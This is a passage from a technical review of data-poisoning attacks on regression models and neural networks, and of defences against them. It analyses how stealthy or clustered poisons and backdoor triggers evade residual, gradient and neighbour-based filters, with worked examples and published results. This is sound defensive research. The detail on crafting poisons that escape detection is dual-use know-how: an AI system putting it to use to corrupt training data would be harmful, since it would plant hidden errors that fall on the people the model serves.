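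Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) found in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* that correlated features make the problem even harder. They measure the difficulty by the condition number κ, the ratio of the features' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, κ is 19. Their algorithm reaches an error of order σ√(εκ) with about d/ε⁴ records, as long as εκ is small. When κ is 19, εκ reaches 1 once about 5% of the records are poisoned. They give evidence that, beyond that point, fast algorithms with too few records may do little better than ignoring the features.

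The table summarises these results for normal features, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The best possible error is of order σε in every row.

| Covariance of the features | Records needed | Error of the best fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Known | d/ε² | σε if the attacker only adds records, σε·log(1/ε) if the attacker replaces them |
| Unknown | d²/ε² | σε·log(1/ε) |
| Unknown | d/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ), for small εκ |

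*Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) achieves the error in the second row without first estimating the covariance. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) gives evidence that no fast algorithm can match the best possible estimator, even when the defender has prior beliefs about the parameters.

### An attacker who trades damage for stealth

The theory describes the worst attack on the best defence, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested common defences on real data. Their attacker wants to cause errors while keeping the poisons close to the clean relationship, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between these goals. At 1 the attacker cares only about damage. At 0.3 it cares mostly about stealth but still does some damage, and at 0.1 it cares almost entirely about stealth.

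The experiments used four datasets: Lending Club loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Poisons replaced a share of the training records, set at seven levels from 0 to 45%, and each result is an average over ten random splits of the data. The attacker knew the training data and the model but designed the poisons for an undefended model. The researchers rescaled all the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean records, which a real defender could not do.

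The defences compared were TRIM, Huber's loss and SEVER, which scores points by their pull on the model's parameters. Each result is the percentage by which a defence lowers the error on clean test data, compared with the undefended model trained on the same poisoned data. A negative result means the defence made the model worse.

Stealthier attacks did less damage to the undefended model, so defences had less to repair. At the stealthiest setting, most defences made the model worse. Huber's loss performed poorly at every stealth setting on all datasets except the appliances data.

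Some defences failed even against the attacker who cared only about damage. They helped when the share of poisoned points was low, for example below 15%, but did harm when it was higher. TRIM and SEVER mostly followed this pattern, and so did Proda, which the researchers tested in a second comparison with their own defence, BayesClean. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that deploying a defence may create a false sense of security.

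They attribute the failures at high poison shares to a shifted reference fit, like the one in their synthetic example. The experiment's settings may also have contributed.

### How much of the loss comes from over-trimming?

TRIM, SEVER and Proda discarded 40% of the training points at every poison level. If 15% of the points were poisoned, even a perfect filter with this setting would discard clean points making up 25% of the dataset, as well as all the poisons. If 45% were poisoned, poisons would still make up about 8% of the points it kept.

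The cost of discarding clean records depends on how many there are for each feature. Under normal noise, trimming 40% of a clean dataset leaves a fit only as precise as one that used 13% of it. Combining that figure with the usual approximation for least squares, in which the error on new cases is σ²(1 + (d + 1)/N), gives a rough estimate of the loss with no poisons at all:

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Estimated rise in error from trimming 40% |
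|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 35% |
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | 17% |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 12% |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 1% |

The true losses may have been smaller, because the researchers trained each linear model for only 30 to 70 steps starting from zero, which acts much like a penalty on large weights. Still, over-trimming could account for much of the harm on the Boston data when the attack was very stealthy and did little damage of its own, but it can explain little of the harm on the appliances data. It also does not explain the poor results of Huber's loss, which has no rejection share.

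The defences mostly did worse as the poison share rose, which is the reverse of what over-trimming would cause. The opening example shows how this can happen. With plenty of data and all poisons 1.5σ above the true mean, repeated trimming from the overall mean settles at these errors:

| Poison share | No defence | Trimming the true share | Always trimming 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15σ | 0.25σ | 0 |
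| 20% | 0.30σ | 0.62σ | 0 |
| 30% | 0.45σ | 1.00σ | 1.17σ |
| 40% | 0.60σ | 1.34σ | 1.34σ |

Up to a poison share of 20%, the aggressive filter does better than one set to the true share, because it keeps only the central values and the poisons lie just outside them. At 30% this no longer works, because the poisons have pulled the mean too close to them, and each round of trimming moves it closer. Rejecting a fixed 40% of points may therefore have made the defences look too good at low poison levels, at least on the larger datasets.

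The test of Proda was weaker for another reason. Proda's groups are supposed to have more points than the dataset has features. The datasets have between 13 and 88 features, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used groups of five points to reduce computing time. Meeting the minimum is impractical for the loan data, but on the Boston data, groups of 14 would have required only about 260 draws at a poison share of 20% and about 50,000 at 45%. We can therefore learn little from the results about how Proda performs with groups of a permitted size.

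A fairer comparison would run each filter at several rejection shares, including the true one and one estimated from the data, as iTrim does. It would also include a control that deletes the same number of points at random and an ideal filter that removes exactly the poisons. The gap between the ideal filter and the real one would show how much accuracy was lost by choosing the wrong points. Counting the surviving poisons would help show whether a defence lost accuracy by keeping poisons or by discarding useful clean records. TRIM should be run from many starting points, like the older algorithm for least trimmed squares. The attacks should also be stronger, because an attacker who knew the defence could probably do more damage than this one did, and the study may therefore have made the defences look better than they are.

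### Hidden poisons and harmful poisons

It is easy to slide from the claim that a defender cannot identify the poisons to the claim that they do serious harm. For ordinary least squares there is a limit on the overall harm that hidden poisons can do. Suppose every poison lies within kσ of the fit to the clean data, and the defender trains on everything. Then the mean squared error over the clean training points rises by at most

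(k²σ²/4) · ε/(1 − ε)

This bound holds for any number of features and any feature values. We can rescale the features so that the clean data constrain the fit equally in every direction. If the poisons constrain some direction s² times as strongly as the clean data do, they move the fit in that direction by at most s/(1 + s²) times their combined offset (the square root of the sum of their squared offsets). This factor is never more than one half. The combined offset of p poisons is at most kσ√p, so the squared changes in the predictions for the n clean points add up to at most k²σ²p/4. Dividing by n gives the bound, since p/n equals ε/(1 − ε).

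For poisons within 2σ, the bound is σ² times the ratio of poisons to clean points. If such poisons make up 1% of the data, they can raise the mean squared error by at most about 1% of σ², which is hardly noticeable. The limit rises to 11% of σ² when they make up 10% of the data, and to 67% when they make up 40%. This supports the view of Jagielski and colleagues that poisons with small residuals do little damage, but only when there are few of them. Many small offsets can add up to a large error because they all push in the same direction, while the noise in the clean points cancels out.

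The bound does not protect a model trained after trimming, because the filter may discard clean points that were limiting the poison's effect on the fit. At a poison share of 40% in the example above, trimming raises the error of the mean from 0.60σ to 1.34σ, which is well outside the bound. A filter with a fixed cutoff is safer here than one that must remove a set number of points. In the opening example, a defender who knew σ and removed only points more than 2.5σ from the current mean would have an error of about 0.16σ, close to the undefended model's 0.15σ.

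Even when the average harm is small, a few patients can bear most of it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clean patients carry a rare genetic variant, and the model has a separate weight for it. An attacker adds 20 false carriers, each with a dose 1.5σ above what real carriers need. The false records make up 2% of the data but two thirds of the records for carriers, so the model's prediction for carriers rises by

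(20/30) × 1.5σ = 1σ

Each false record then lies only 0.5σ from the fitted value, so no sensible cutoff would flag it. The mean squared error over all clean patients rises by 1% of σ². For the ten real carriers, the error roughly doubles, and each predicted dose is 1σ too high.

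## Do residuals still separate the points for neural networks?

Residuals sometimes still separate poisoned from clean points in neural networks, depending on when the defender measures them and where the poisoned points lie. In the example of the rare genetic variant, the false records could have small residuals because the model had a separate weight for carriers. A neural network can similarly fit almost any group of records it can distinguish, even without a feature for that group. A large enough network trained for long enough can fit every record exactly.

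### Models that fit every point

In a linear model, the leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters. With as many independent parameters as training points, every leverage h is 1. A poisoned point's residual, (1 − h)δ, is then zero, however large its false value δ. The usual correction, dividing the residual by 1 − h, gives zero divided by zero.

Trimming fails for a related reason. TRIM searches for the set of n points with the smallest loss, but a model that can fit any n points exactly has zero loss on every such set. TRIM starts by fitting a random subset. Those points then have the smallest residuals, so it keeps them all, including any poisoned points, and stops.

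### Early, late and held-out residuals

Before a network fits everything, it usually fits some points sooner than others. When it takes a small training step on squared error, the residual at point i changes approximately as follows:

rᵢ ← rᵢ − η Σⱼ kᵢⱼ rⱼ

Here η is the step size, and kᵢⱼ measures how much correcting the prediction at point j moves the prediction at point i. These numbers change as a real network trains, but we can hold them fixed in a simple example.

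Suppose 90 ordinary clean patients have a recorded value of 0, and ten poisoned points among them have a value of 10. Another ten poisoned points, also at 10, sit together in a corner of the feature space with no clean patients. One clean patient, unlike all the others, has a true value of 10. The value of k is 2 for a point with itself, 1 for two different points in the same group, and 0 for points in different groups. The model starts by predicting 0 everywhere, and η is 0.001.

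In a group of m points, each step then shrinks the average residual by a fraction 0.001(m + 1), but shrinks the differences between points by a fraction of only 0.001. So the model quickly learns what a large group has in common and only slowly learns the exceptions. The last column shows held-out residuals. For these, the defender splits each group as evenly as possible into five folds, trains fully on four and measures residuals on the fifth, for each fold in turn.

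| Points | Residual size after 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean patients | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Poisons among them | 8.14 | 5.46 | 0.06 | 9.01 |
| Poisons in the corner | 3.31 | 0.04 | below 0.001 | 1.11 |
| Unusual clean patient | 8.19 | 3.68 | below 0.001 | 10 |

After 100 steps, the unusual clean patient still has the largest residual. After 500, the ten largest residuals belong to the ten poisons that contradict the ordinary patients. By 5,000 steps, all the residuals are tiny. The poisons in the ordinary group still have larger residuals than the clean patients there, but a cutoff in milligrams would flag nothing. A defender who relies on early residuals therefore has to decide when to stop training, and the best time depends on how the points are grouped, which the defender doesn't know.

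Held-out residuals avoid this problem, because a model cannot memorise a record it has not seen. They expose the contradictory poisons even after full training. But they are largest for the unusual clean patient, and they barely expose the ten poisons in the corner. Masking occurs again here, because each model trains on eight of those ten and so predicts the other two well. If one contributor supplied all ten, the defender could hold out that contributor's records together. This would raise the poisons' residuals to 10, but their residuals would then look just like the unusual clean patient's.

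### Poisons that contradict nothing

The two kinds of poison in this example resemble two attacks that Müller and colleagues tested on nonlinear models. In one, the poisoned points lie near the corners of the feature space and have extreme recorded values. With 10% poisons, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Two other nonlinear methods, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, behaved similarly. The same attack is effective against linear models because they have to fit one plane to both the corners and the ordinary records, while a nonlinear model can curve to fit both.

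The error of 0.051 is oddly high, since most models in the study had a clean mean squared error of around 0.003. The supplement describes these results as mean absolute errors in one place and mean squared errors in another. Under normal noise, a mean absolute error of 0.051 would correspond to a mean squared error of about 0.004, which is much closer to the other models' results. If 0.051 is a mean squared error, the network fitted the clean data badly even before poisoning, and its stability under poisoning would be less impressive.

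The other was the attack from the earlier Warfarin tests, which falsified only recorded values. Nonlinear models had no general advantage here, because bending cannot reconcile two very different values at nearly the same position. On the Warfarin data with 2% poisons, the mean absolute errors in mg per week were:

| Model | Clean data | With poisons | Poisons, then iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
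| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

So trimming worked about as well for the network as for linear models. These poisons lay far from the clean values around them, and the network evidently did not memorise them before the filter could rank them. Besides Huber's loss, only support vector regression held up across the 26 datasets, probably because its loss also limits the influence of a large residual. On the Warfarin data, a linear model with Huber's loss did better with the poisons left in than the neural network did on clean data, so a defender may not need a network for a dataset like this one.

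A filter may therefore do little harm by missing the corner poisons. They have small residuals and do little damage because no clean records nearby conflict with them. But this damage is averaged over held-out records, which rarely lie in the corners. A real patient with such unusual features could get a prediction based almost entirely on false records.

### Small networks and stealthy poisons

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated their tests of stealthy poisons on neural networks with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units, using the loan and heart-disease data. As with linear regression, most defences did poorly once the attacker cared about stealth. On the loan data, TRIM, Huber's loss and SEVER generally improved the networks less than they improved linear models. Some defended networks were worse than undefended ones.

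The smaller improvement may be due to the loss of training data rather than to the filters finding fewer poisons. The loan network has 3,121 parameters by my count of its layers, and the training set has 3,361 records. The fixed 40% trim left about 2,017 records, fewer than one per parameter. The linear model had only 89 parameters to estimate from the same number of records, so the trim probably hurt it less.

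These experiments also give little evidence about networks that fit every point. The researchers trained on the whole dataset at each step and took only 90 steps for the loan network and 100 for the heart-disease one. These step counts are closer to the early columns of the table above than to the late ones, so the residuals were probably still well above zero. The filters performed poorly anyway because the poisoned points lay close to the clean data.

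The reference fit can use a different model from the one the defender ultimately wants to train. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues filtered the data with a Bayesian linear model before training the network, and this was competitive with the other defences in most cases. A linear model cannot curve to fit a small group of poisoned points, so it is less likely to give them residuals near zero. However, clean points may also have large residuals wherever the true relationship is curved.

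### Hidden triggers

A backdoor attack leaves a model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it give wrong predictions for inputs with a particular mark, called a trigger. *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (Simonov, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used a combination of feature ranges that some real houses or patients already had as the trigger. Only the recorded target values of those cases were false. On the Warfarin data, with doses scaled to between 0 and 1, the mean squared error for patients with the trigger reached about 0.3 in the most harmful version. The error on clean data never exceeded 0.02, so a check of overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

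Simonov used ordinary linear regression, so the results show how residuals cope with triggers before a network adds its own difficulties. The filter used studentised residuals, which correct for leverage:

tᵢ = rᵢ / √(MSE · (1 − hᵢ))

It flagged points with |tᵢ| above 3. The thesis reports the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

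A score of 1 means that the filter flagged all the poisons and nothing else. For the more extreme of two kinds of false value, the scores were:

| House prices: poison share | F1 | Warfarin: poison share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.93 | 1.41% | 0.96 |
| 2.68% | 0.97 | 2.86% | 0.98 |
| 4.11% | 0.95 | 4.40% | 0.76 |
| 6.43% | 0.87 | 6.88% | 0.70 |

The filter did well when there were few poisons, but on the Warfarin data its score fell sharply once the poisoning rate passed about 3%. If every point it flagged at a rate of 6.88% was poisoned, it caught only 54% of the poisons. Simonov suggests that the model adapts to the attacked points as they become more common.

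Part of the fall comes from the poisons inflating the noise scale, as in the example without features. Ignoring the leverage correction, the root mean square of the poisons' scores is at most 1/√ε, where ε is the poisoned share. This limit falls from 8.4 at a share of 1.41% to 3.8 at 6.88%, not far above the cutoff of 3. Noise in the clean data lowers the scores further.

Simonov points out that even perfect detection would leave the model with few records of marked patients. Those patients are real, and someone has to find their true doses before the model can learn from them.

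Triggers are harder to find with a network because it can learn a separate rule for marked inputs, much as it did for the poisons in the corner. Both marked and unmarked training points can then have small residuals. Holding out random folds doesn't help much, because many marked points remain in the training folds.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, studied such triggers in networks that estimate where a person is looking or how the head is turned. They assume the defender has the trained network and a small clean dataset, but not the poisoned training data, so the defender cannot compute training residuals. Residuals on clean images would not help detect the backdoor either, because the network predicts those images correctly. Their defence instead searches for a small change to the images that makes the network give nearly the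 same answer for all of them.

### A residual test over sequences

Some neural networks, called world models, take the current state of an environment and an action, such as a robot's movement, and predict the next state. A planning program can use these predictions to compare possible actions and choose one. For a world model, the residual is the distance between the recorded next state and the predicted one.

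*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested a defender with an unusually good reference fit. The world model had already trained on a million clean transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It was about to train on 5,000 new ones, and in the main experiments the attacker could falsify the recorded next state in up to 10% of these. The defender measured residuals against the original clean model, which the poisons had not affected.

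The test adds up evidence along each sequence, in case many slightly large residuals matter more than a single one. If xₜ is the residual at step t and m is the median residual in clean data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − κ)

The allowance κ stops ordinary variation from building up, and the defender flags a sequence if its total ever passes a threshold set on clean sequences. The researchers tried the test on a robot arm pushing an object and a simulated humanoid walking, with poisons that resembled clean data to different degrees:

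| Task | Resemblance to clean data | AUROC | Poisoned sequences flagged | Clean sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Low | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing | Medium | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Pushing | High | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking | Low | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking | Medium | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Walking | High | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

On the pushing task, the test flagged 20 of 50 sequences with conspicuous poisons, 4 of 50 with poisons that closely resembled clean data, and 3 of 50 clean sequences. The walking results are less precise because they are based on ten sequences of each kind.

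Adding up residuals helps only if the poisons' residuals are larger than usual. Suppose one transition in ten is false, and its residual exceeds the clean median m by D. If the other nine residuals average m, the total changes by D − 10κ over ten steps, ignoring the floor at zero, so it tends to grow only if D is more than ten times the allowance κ. The stealthiest poisons had residuals about as large as the model's ordinary prediction errors, so D was close to zero and adding up the residuals would help little.

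At the stealthy settings in the main results, these poisons still lowered the average score in all twelve tasks, by between 4% and 25%. A planner uses predictions to choose actions, so errors that look ordinary at each step can still lead it to choose bad actions.

Hu and colleagues also tried trimming during training on the walking task. The filter discarded 20% of the transitions, twice the share the attacker had altered, and the attack did more damage than without the filter. In a related comparison on the same task, the poisoned model's average score was 521 without trimming and 183 with it, against 868 for a clean model. The standard deviations were above 330, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers suspect that the poisons led the filter to remove clean transitions, as happened with the poisons at the edge of the data in linear regression.

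## What can a defender use besides the size of a residual?

A poisoned point with a small residual may still have unusual features, strongly influence one part of the model, or contradict a record that the defender has checked by hand. Methods that use these clues fix some weaknesses of residual filters but rely on assumptions of their own. A defender can also limit how much poisoned points can change any one prediction, without trying to identify them.

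### How far each point moves the fit

Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, measures how much all the fitted values would change if the defender left out one point. For a point with residual rᵢ and leverage hᵢ, it is

Dᵢ = rᵢ² hᵢ / ((d + 1) s² (1 − hᵢ)²)

where s² is the estimated noise variance and d the number of features. Statisticians usually inspect points with a distance above 1, or above 4/N in larger datasets.

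Cook's distance works well against a single poisoned point with high leverage. When the poisoned point in the six-point example lies at x = 20, its residual is only 0.24, but its Cook's distance is about 65. No clean point has a Cook's distance above 0.32.

Cook's distance fails against groups of poisons, because leaving out one poison changes the fit little while the others remain. In the edge cluster, with 75 clean points on y = 0 and 25 poisons at x = 1, y = 10, each poison has a Cook's distance of 0.020. The clean point nearest to them has a distance of 0.034, and the cutoff of 4/N is 0.04. The filter would flag nothing, and a defender who removed the point with the largest distance would remove a clean one.

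Bounded-influence weights limit each point's pull without having to identify the bad ones. Under Huber's loss alone, the 25 poisons could overwhelm the clean points if placed beyond x = 4/3. If the defender also gives every point beyond x = 1 a weight of 1/|x|, the poisons' total pull on the slope is at most 25k however far out they lie, where k is the cap on residuals. The clean points can counter a pull of about 33k, so they hold the line in place. As the number of features grows, the breakdown point of these methods falls and the protection weakens.

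### Filtering unusual features first

A defender can also delete points with outlying features and then fit the rest with Huber's loss. Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh analysed this combination in their 2020 paper on covariate filtering. The filter limits the features and Huber's loss limits the residuals, so their product is limited. Corruption of both features and responses then becomes more like corruption of responses alone, which Huber's loss handles well.

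On the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, a filter based on robust distances would remove all ten bad leverage points before the regression starts. It would also remove the four good leverage points, which carry the most information about the slopes.

The loss can be much greater for rare groups. If 1% of patients carry a genetic variant, each carrier lies about ten standard deviations from the mean of that feature. A filter that deletes everyone beyond three standard deviations deletes every carrier, leaving no data from which to estimate their dose. The method therefore works only if the unusual cases are dispensable or the same relationship can be estimated from the remaining data.

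### Gradients instead of residuals

Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published SEVER in 2019. It scores each point by its gradient, which is the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters. For squared loss, apart from sign and a constant factor, the gradient is the residual times the features:

gᵢ = rᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ includes a 1 for the constant. SEVER then works in rounds:

1. Fit the model to the current data and compute every point's gradient.
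2. Subtract the average gradient and find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
3. Score each point by its squared gradient along that direction.
4. Remove points with high scores and refit, until the variation is no longer suspicious or a set number of rounds is over.

A short calculation shows why this direction matters. At the least-squares fit, all the gradients sum to zero. Suppose the clean gradients average to a vector of length G, which means that the clean data would prefer a different fit. The poisons must cancel this pull, so if their share is ε, their own gradients average (1 − ε)G/ε in the opposite direction. The variance along that direction is then at least

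(1 − ε)G² + ε · ((1 − ε)G/ε)² = (1 − ε)G²/ε

If the variance is at most V in every direction, it follows that

G ≤ √(εV/(1 − ε))

Once the gradients vary no more than clean ones should, any remaining poisons can have only a limited effect, even if the defender hasn't found them. With standardised features and well-behaved noise, V is about σ², which gives an error of order σ√ε. Many of the fast algorithms for full corruption also check whether the data vary more in some direction than clean data could.

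SEVER's score works on the edge cluster where trimming failed. With 25 poisons, 13 clean points have larger residuals than the poisons, but only eight have higher gradient scores. Removing the 25 points with the highest scores therefore removes 17 poisons, compared with 12 when removing by residual. After refitting, the other eight poisons have the highest scores, and the next round removes them.

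Among points with the same features, SEVER ranks by residual just as trimming does, so a swamped clean point still ranks above the poisons beside it. SEVER also assumes that clean gradients do not vary wildly. Heavy-tailed noise can violate that assumption, as can a rare group whose features relate differently to the response.

Practical versions also require the defender to specify how much to remove. Lin, Roy and colleagues, in *Model Residuals as Shields*, ran SEVER with its default setting of 30% on four datasets without any poisons. It discarded about 76% of the clean points in each, as would four rounds of removing 30% of the remaining points. With 8,000 or more training points to start from, the test error rose by no more than 10%, but losing so many records would be a serious problem for a small medical dataset.

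### Distances to neighbours

Another family of defences asks whether a record fits in among its neighbours. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as one moves away from a point. With aⱼ as the distance to the j-th of the k nearest neighbours, and a_max as the largest of these distances, the usual estimate is

LID = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σⱼ ln(aⱼ / a_max) )

A point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a LID of 1.7. An isolated point with neighbours at 10, 11, 12 and 13 has a LID of 7.9, because from far away all the neighbours are about equally distant.

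BIG-LID, which Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, in *Closing the BIG-LID*, designed for nonlinear regression, combines this measure with influence:

1. Find the training points for which a small change would most affect the error on a validation set. Poisons are usually more common among these than in the whole dataset.
2. Take the logarithm of each one's LID and fit a mixture of two normal curves.
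3. Mark the points that probably belong to the curve with the higher LID, and give them a low weight.
4. Retrain and repeat, then keep the model with the lowest validation error.

Tests of BIG-LID used house, heart-disease and household-appliance data with up to 10% poisons. Without a defence, 10% poisons raised the mean squared error by 24% on the house data, 29% on heart disease and 7% on appliances. With 6% poisons, BIG-LID kept the increase below 5% on the house and appliance data. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber's loss did worse than no defence in most cases.

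Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute TRIM's poor results to the clean points it discarded, and their own method had the same problem. Deleting the points that BIG-LID flagged raised the error, so they gave those points less weight instead.

Masking can also defeat the neighbour test. If a poison has four other poisons at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its LID is again 1.7, the same as for an ordinary clean point. If it has only the first three nearby and its fourth neighbour is at distance 10, its LID falls to 0.3, so a rule that flags high values would miss it. A related measure called N-LID divides the average LID of a point's neighbours by the point's own LID, which makes it sensitive to unusually low values. A defender who relies on either measure has to assume something about how the poisons cluster.

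Distances are also little help in detecting response-only corruption when there are many features. In a dataset with hundreds of features, a false dose changes only one coordinate, so it barely affects which patients are a given patient's nearest neighbours.

The researchers also tested an attacker who tried to keep the poisons' LID low. With 10% poisons, this attack raised the error by less than 1%. They attribute this to the nearest neighbours changing as the poisons move, which misleads the attacker's search. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because harmful poisons with ordinary LID values may still exist even though this search didn't find them.

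BIG-LID also relies on its validation set twice, to find influential points and to choose the final model. If that set contains poisoned points too, BIG-LID can favour a poisoned model, for the same reason that cross-validation does.

### A few records known to be clean

A defender can use verified records as a reference that the attacker has not altered. For example, a hospital might recheck a few dozen doses against its original files.

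Training on verified records alone is rarely practical. With 10% poisons and normal noise, the unavoidable error in a mean is 0.14σ, however much data there is. The average of 51 verified doses has the same standard error, so a small trusted set can estimate a single mean about as accurately as an unlimited poisoned one. But a linear model with 89 parameters, like the one for the loan data, would need roughly 4,600 verified records to reach that accuracy.

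A defender who has verified some of the records can use them to check the others. DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), which Xuezhou Zhang, Xiaojin Zhu and Stephen Wright proposed in 2018, looks for the training points that contribute most to the model's errors on these verified records, or trusted items. It ranks the points by how likely their recorded values are to be false. This can expose a poisoned point with a small residual, because a poisoned model that fits that point closely may still be wrong on the trusted items.

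Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave DUTI a trusted set about 3% as large as the training data. It did well on most of their datasets but poorly on the Boston house prices. The size of the trusted set may explain this:

| Dataset | Trusted items | Parameters in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 101 | 89 |
| Heart disease | 48 | 29 |
| Boston house prices | 8 | 14 |
| Appliances | 296 | 17 |

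Only the Boston data had fewer trusted records than parameters. Eight records cannot determine 14 parameters, so a badly poisoned model could still fit all eight. A trusted set must also include the kinds of cases the defender cares about. If none of the verified patients carries a rare variant, they provide no direct check on the dose for carriers.

A defender may only want to know whether an attack has happened. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that in classification, an attack that plants a working trigger must leave a detectable statistical trace, provided that the source of the data was clean at some earlier point. Their test builds on conformal prediction. For each of two datasets, it forms the set of points that would not look too strange beside that dataset. If the datasets are independent and the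 order of their points carries no information, a new point should fall in both sets with probability at least

(1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are the error rates allowed for the two sets. With both at 10%, this is 81%, and a much lower overlap suggests tampering. On two image datasets, the test's error rates were close to those of the best existing detectors.

Esfandiari and colleagues explicitly exclude regression. Their definition of a successful attack requires the model to give the label the attacker wants, whereas an attack on a regression can succeed to varying degrees. Still, comparing new data with clean data should help in regression too. In the two indistinguishable cases from the discussion of hidden poisons, 10% poisons shift the mean by 0.14σ. With 1,000 clean doses and 1,000 suspect ones, that shift is about three standard errors. The defender would have good evidence that something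 was wrong with the new data, even though a filter that removed only points more likely poisoned than clean would catch just 5% of the poisons.

### When most of the data are poisoned

If more than half the data are poisons, a method that trusts the majority will tend to fit them. Lin and colleagues designed a method for this situation in electricity grids, where attackers may tamper with many sensors and meters. It divides the data into two groups, fits a model to the first, and looks for the division that makes this model as wrong as possible about the second. Writing A for the first group, B for the second and f_A for the model, the method solves

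maximise over A and B: (1/|B|) · Σ_{i∈B} (yᵢ − f_A(xᵢ))²

where f_A minimises the squared residuals in A plus a penalty, with strength λ, that favours smooth functions. The problem has two levels because every candidate division requires its own fit. To make the search manageable, the method gives each point a weight between 0 and 1 and rounds the weights at the end. It does not need to know the poison share.

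The original six-point example, with the poison at (2, 10), shows why the method needs a penalty on steep lines. The correct division puts only the poison in B. The line through the other five points misses it by 8, which gives a score of 64. But if A contains only the poison and the clean point at (3, 3), the line through them is steep and misses the other four points by 24, 16, 8 and 8, which gives a score of 240. Without the penalty, the method would choose this wrong division over the correct one.

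The same thing happened in a synthetic test with one feature and 50% poisons. When λ was 0.01, the fitted curve oscillated between clean points and poisons. Raising λ to 55 cut the test error by a factor of about 300, to within 10% of the error of a model trained only on clean data.

Below 50%, the method often separated the points better than iTrim did. The table gives precision and then the detection rate, for poisons with extreme recorded values and for clean values altered by random noise:

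| Data and poisons | Poison share | Two-level method | iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated grid stability, extreme values | 10% | 100%, 100% | 93%, 100% |
| Simulated grid stability, extreme values | 40% | 100%, 100% | 10%, 7% |
| Household electricity, random noise | 20% | 66%, 1% | 67%, 25% |

Many of the randomly altered values were close to the originals, so missing them did little harm. When the data contained no poisons, the two-level method wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 4.3% of the points, depending on the dataset.

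When 50% or more of the points are poisoned, the defender cannot tell from the recorded data alone which group is clean. The method therefore fits one model to each group and uses ten verified records to choose between the models and to help choose λ. With exactly 50% poisoned, the chosen models had between 0.9 and 3.4 times the test error of a model trained only on clean data.

The verified records account for much of the defense's success. When Lin and colleagues gave iTrim verified records too, it could also handle data in which 90% of the recorded values were too high by a fixed amount, and it detected at least 94% of the poisons. Trimming had fitted the poisoned majority and discarded the clean minority, and the verified records showed that the "clean" and "poisoned" labels needed swapping.

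Ten records are enough only if the two models differ clearly. With normal noise, a defender using ten records would choose correctly between two constant predictions 99.9% of the time if the predictions are 2σ apart, but only 67% of the time if they are 0.28σ apart. The method also assumes that two groups are enough. If 90% of the data are poisoned, the poisoned points could form nine groups as large as the clean one, each with its own relationship. The defender would then need at least ten candidate models.

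### Intervals based on the model's uncertainty

BayesClean, the defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed in 2026, replaces the fixed number of discarded points with an interval around each prediction. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every point a predicted mean μ and a predictive variance τ². The variance has two parts:

τ² = noise variance + uncertainty about the parameters at that point

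The method estimates the noise from the data, so the intervals widen when poisons make the data look noisier. It accepts points inside an inner limit of c₁ = 0.5 predictive standard deviations, flags those between the inner limit and an outer limit of c₂ = 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers dropped the flagged points too, so only the inner limit affected which points were kept.

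The rule as printed is odd. It accepts a point when

|y| ≤ |μ + c₁τ|

whereas an interval around the prediction would require |y − μ| ≤ c₁τ. The two rules treat clean points with normal noise very differently:

| Prediction | Clean points rejected by the printed rule | By a symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Well above zero | 31%, all with high values | 62% |
| Well below zero | 69%, all but the highest values | 62% |

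The data are standardised, so predictions fall on both sides of zero. On clean data, the printed rule would leave values on average 0.5τ too low where predictions are high and 1.1τ too high where they are low, so the refitted model would be too flat. The paper's text and algorithm give the rule in the same form, but the experiments may have used a symmetric version, because the good results at low poison shares would otherwise be surprising.

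In comparisons with TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI on four datasets, BayesClean was competitive when there were few poisons and the attacker cared only about damage. It did better than most of the others once poisons made up more than about 20% to 30% of the data, even when they were stealthy. In the synthetic example where TRIM began to miss poisons at about 24%, BayesClean still removed them at 30%. In the tests on real data, TRIM, SEVER and Proda had to discard 40% of the points regardless of the share of poisons, which may explain part of BayesClean's advantage.

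A model without features suggests why a symmetric version would be more stable than trimming. Suppose again that all the poisons lie 1.5σ above the true mean and that there is plenty of data. The last column shows the error after one pass with a limit of half the overall standard deviation:

| Poison share | No defence | Trimming the true share | One pass with a symmetric limit |
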